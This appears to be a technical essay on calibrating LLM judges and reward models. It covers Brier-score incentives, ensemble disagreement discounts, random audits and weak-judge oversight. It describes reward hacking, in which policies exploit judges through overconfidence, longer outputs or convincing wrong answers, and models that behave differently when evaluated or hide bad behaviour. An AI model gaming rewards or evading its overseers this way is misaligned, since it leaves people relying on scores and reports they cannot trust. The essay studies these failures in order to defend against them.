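Suppose a company trains its judge to minimise costs. As in Gupta's example, a human check costs 1 and a wrong accepted verdict costs 5. The system accepts a verdict when the judge is at least 80% confident. The company discovers only one in ten of the wrong verdicts it accepts, so training can penalise the judge only for that tenth. The table shows the judge's options when its verdict has a 60% chance of being right.

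| Reported confidence | Result | True expected cost | Expected cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, honest | Escalated | 1 | 1 |
| 90%, overstated | Accepted | 5 × 0.4 = 2 | 0.1 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

Overstating doubles the company's cost, but it reduces the judge's penalty by four fifths. If the company discovers a share *d* of the accepted errors, overstating pays for a verdict with probability *p* of being right whenever

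$$5d(1-p)<1.$$

When *d* is below 0.2, this holds for every verdict, however doubtful. When *d* is 1, the judge's incentives match the company's, but it still gains nothing from distinguishing 81% from 99%.

A team that tries several prompts and keeps the one with the fewest escalations is also selecting for overconfidence, even if nobody intends it.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score removes this incentive. If a verdict is right with probability *p* and the judge reports *q*, the expected penalty is

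$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared difference is zero only when *q* = *p*. Reporting 90% for a verdict with a 60% chance of being right adds 0.09 to the expected penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. One is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome. Its expected value is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which falls as *q* rises whenever *p* is above 0.5. A judge therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 100% confidence in every verdict that is more likely right than wrong by its own estimate.

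The Brier score works only if the team learns the outcomes of accepted verdicts as well as escalated ones. If the team scores only the escalated verdicts, the judge can avoid the penalty by overstating its confidence.

Used alone, the Brier score also gives a model no reason to be right. A model can give an answer it knows is false, report 0% confidence and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a correct answer. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value are

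$$R=y-(q-y)^2,\qquad \mathbb E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

An honest report earns *p*², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. Ordinary training on correctness alone rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, so it encourages guessing and does nothing to make stated confidence accurate.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails in this combination because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, scores −0.19 on average, while a deliberately false answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The false answer scores better unless the model's best answer has at least about a 65% chance of being right. A judge choosing between two responses doesn't have this problem, because it can be sure that one verdict is wrong only if it is sure that the other is right.

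### How far trained honesty carries over

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked a passage needed to answer them. They trained another version on 15,000 maths problems, then tested both on other kinds of questions.

| Training material | Reward | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | Brier score, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
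|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Correctness | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Correctness and Brier | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Adding the Brier term roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks and barely changed accuracy on familiar ones. Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward rather than the prompt, which asked the model to analyse its uncertainty. Given a similar prompt, the model that Damani and colleagues trained only on correctness still had an expected calibration error of 0.39 on the tasks unlike HotpotQA.

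The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is seven times the error on familiar ones. The maths model's Brier score of 0.28 on unfamiliar tasks is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 50%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error is often high outside the training domain and that their models can still give high confidence to contradictory answers. Their experiments used models that answer questions, so they didn't test how well this training works for judges.

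*RL-ARC* (2026) also trains reasoning models with a reward that builds on correctness minus the Brier score. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that a fixed reward for expressing uncertainty can make a model too cautious or overconfident. Their method adjusts the reward based on how much the model has improved and how hard each question is.

### Training searches for the evaluator's mistakes

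Using a judge's scores to train another model, usually called the policy, also reinforces the responses that the judge overrates, even if the judge is honest.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses a simple version, in which a model writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose all the responses are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. The winner's score is then too high by about 1.5 points on average with 10 responses and 2.5 points with 100. So a judge whose scores are right on average for ordinary responses still scores the winning ones too high. A threshold calibrated on ordinary responses has the same weakness.

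*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploited LLM judges that had no special training in grading school maths. The responses that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a similar result for judges without a reference answer.

### Discounting rewards when evaluators disagree

One variant of the earlier discount, *r* − λσ, subtracts the variance of several reward models' scores. With scores $r_1,\ldots,r_k$ and mean $\bar r$, the discounted reward is

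$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

A stricter alternative uses the lowest of the *k* scores. The next table shows invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 7.84 | −1.52 |
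| Bad answer that fools all five | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.99 |

Suppose several reward models score one good answer and two bad ones. One model scores the first bad answer far too high, and all of them score the second too high. Ranking by the mean score alone would put both bad answers above the good one. Discounting the mean when the models disagree eliminates the first bad answer but barely lowers the score of the second, because the models agree on it.

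Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported encouraging early results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for people, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of its preference labels to imitate human disagreement. When the policy chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, true quality did not fall from over-optimization if the researchers discounted scores when the models disagreed or used the lowest score. Using the plain mean did not prevent the decline when labels were reversed. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

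The experiment's design favoured ensembles. The reversed labels were random, so the reward models didn't learn a shared bias from them, such as a preference for long answers. The experiment also counted any such bias in the larger model as true quality.

### Why evaluators that share an error don't disagree

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real preference data and found a more limited benefit. Their ensembles worked better when the members differed in pretraining, the initial training on general text, not just in later fine-tuning. When an ensemble with different pretraining chose a summary from many samples, another model preferred that summary to one from the original policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

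All the ensembles still had blind spots. When the policy trained against the ensembles, the share of helpful-assistant answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length, but when the training goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the number of claims that could be wrong.

The summaries show how this can happen even when the models agree. In the training data, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Each reward model could learn that longer is better, but the data contained few human judgments of summaries twice the usual length. If every model extends the same trend, they all give such a summary a high score. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate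 their uncertainty far from the training data, where training can push the policy.

The result for lists is less clear. Only three of the five individual reward models led to the 50% rate, so the other two may have scored lists lower. The plotted ensemble averaged the models' scores, and penalizing disagreement might have prevented some of the increase. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models disagreed more as training went on, so measuring disagreement does detect some of the policy's drift.

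Afrin and Shihab express the problem as a formula. Each judge's error has a shared part *c* and an independent individual part *u*. For *J* judges, the variance of the error in their average score and their expected disagreement are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Errors that all the judges share don't affect how much they disagree. If five judges have only individual errors, each with a variance of 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of their average error is 0.2. If they instead have a shared error with a variance of 1 and individual errors with a variance of 0.1, their disagreement falls tenfold to 0.08, but the variance of their average error rises about fivefold to 1.02.

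No method that uses only the judges' scores can correct a bias they all share. If every judge adds two points for a confident tone, their scores are identical to those of accurate judges in a world where a confident tone really is worth two points. Distinguishing these cases requires information from outside the panel.

### Later work on uncertain rewards

Newer research has clarified the formula more than it has removed this limitation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward from a full probability distribution over possible rewards:

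$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]\approx\bar r-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta}.$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A very large β gives the mean score, and a very small β gives the lowest score. In between, the approximation matches the variance discount with λ = 1/(2β), so the size of the discount follows from a setting the team already has to choose. But if the distribution comes from an ensemble whose members share an error, the formula's result will reflect that error.

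*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement among models with disagreement among human annotators. The method reduced exploitation of the reward by up to 93.6%. These results come from simple decision problems and simulated control tasks, not language models. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward exploitation when a reasoning model later continues learning from new responses.

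Another approach uses a calibrated probability as the reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with their company's own judge, which estimates the probability that a maths answer is right without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. After 100 training steps, Qwen's accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. Rewards based on the answer key raised it to 76.9%, and random rewards raised it by only 0.65 percentage points.

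On the policy's own answers during training, this judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for token probabilities read from the same underlying model. The results suggest that calibration can survive a short training run, but they don't clearly show that better calibration trains a better policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor rate the hypothesis that includes this claim as only partly supported. Xu and colleagues' system replaces uncertain rewards with judgments from a stronger judge, but the benefit for the trained models was small and uncertain.

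### Can a weak judge know when to ask for help?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the main safety argument for evaluators that estimate their own uncertainty. A judge that is inexpensive to run and weaker than the system it oversees won't generalise correctly to every new situation, so it has to detect when it needs guidance from a more reliable source. Its uncertainty should be calibrated against the best oversight available.

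The argument depends on a judge recognising a hard case it can't solve. This is possible in principle, since a student can tell that a proof is beyond them. But a fluent proof with a subtle mistake may look easy, and then the judge will accept it with high confidence. A system that provides help only when the judge's confidence is low may therefore miss the cases where the judge needs it most.

Shah and colleagues give several caveats. Calibration comes naturally to a model trained on the target material with a proper scoring rule, but not to a judge adapted from a general language model, and they describe language models as "spotty" at reporting uncertainty. Many standard methods for estimating uncertainty are hard to apply to large models. The system under oversight may detect that it is being judged and change its behaviour, which breaks the usual assumption that new cases resemble old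 ones. As AI becomes more capable, judges will also face more questions on which people are unsure.

Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test whether such a judge would work, but it suggests that low confidence shouldn't be the only reason for review. If an error would cost 5,000 times as much as a check, even a verdict with 99.9% confidence is worth checking, because the expected loss is five times the cost of the check.

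### Random audits of confident verdicts

The most direct safeguard is to check a random sample of the verdicts the system would otherwise accept without review. A person or an exact test decides whether each one was right. The error rate in the sample estimates selective risk, and multiplying it by coverage gives the unreviewed error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of accepted verdicts are wrong takes about 150 audits that find no errors, and a limit of 1% takes about 300.

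Audits can also correct the incentive to overstate confidence. Suppose the company in the earlier example audits 10% of accepted verdicts and raises the judge's penalty for each error found from 5 to 50. Accepting the 60% verdict then has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 50 × 0.4 = 2, which equals the expected loss from accepting it, so honest escalation, with a penalty of 1, becomes the better choice. However, this makes training noisier because a few audited cases carry very large penalties.

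As of October 2026, there appears to be no published trial of randomly auditing confident verdicts, but related evidence supports the practice. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing cases to label by how much reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing them at random, and that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. A team that reviews only uncertain cases may therefore miss many mistakes.

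Agnihotri and Kapoor found overconfidence that their judge's own probabilities could not have shown. They compared every answer with the answer key during training, even when the key had no effect on the reward. On problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. Training on those problems still helped, perhaps because the method compares answers to the same problem, so overconfidence that is equal for all of them cancels out.

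A team has to draw its audit sample from everything the judge accepts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54 repositories. If the 15 are among the 54 and each counts once, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. The team can audit risky material more often, as long as every accepted case has a known chance of selection and the team adjusts its estimate for those chances.

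### A signal from outside the judge's own statement

A team can also base its decisions on something other than the judge's reported confidence, such as the results of a program's tests or a separate model trained to predict the judge's errors. Training the judge to avoid escalations then doesn't directly reward it for reporting higher confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier on HotpotQA to predict whether answers from the model rewarded only for correctness were right.

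| Source of confidence, on tasks unlike HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the model trained only on correctness | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe of that model | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier for that model | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Statement by the model trained with the Brier reward | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifier was much better than the overconfident model's own statements, but it still ranked errors only slightly better than chance. A model trained to report its confidence honestly did better and didn't need a second large model. A separate signal is therefore not always more accurate than the judge's own reports. Its main advantage is that it can reveal when training has distorted them.

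That advantage disappears if the signal becomes part of the training reward. Shah and colleagues recommend checking a trained system with methods that weren't used to train it, since training against a judge may teach the system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The same precaution makes sense for confidence, so a team might keep one error predictor out of training and use it only for checks.

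The outside signal's mistakes also need to differ from the judge's. Afrin and Shihab show that when a team uses one stronger judge as its standard, random errors in that standard look the same as an error shared by the whole panel. They suggest using two standards that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a judge that played no part in training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* proposes rewarding answers that a verifier can confirm, which also assumes that the verifier and the policy make largely independent mistakes. This remedy requires a verifier that can solve the task and a final answer that software can match exactly, which rules out most essays and advice.
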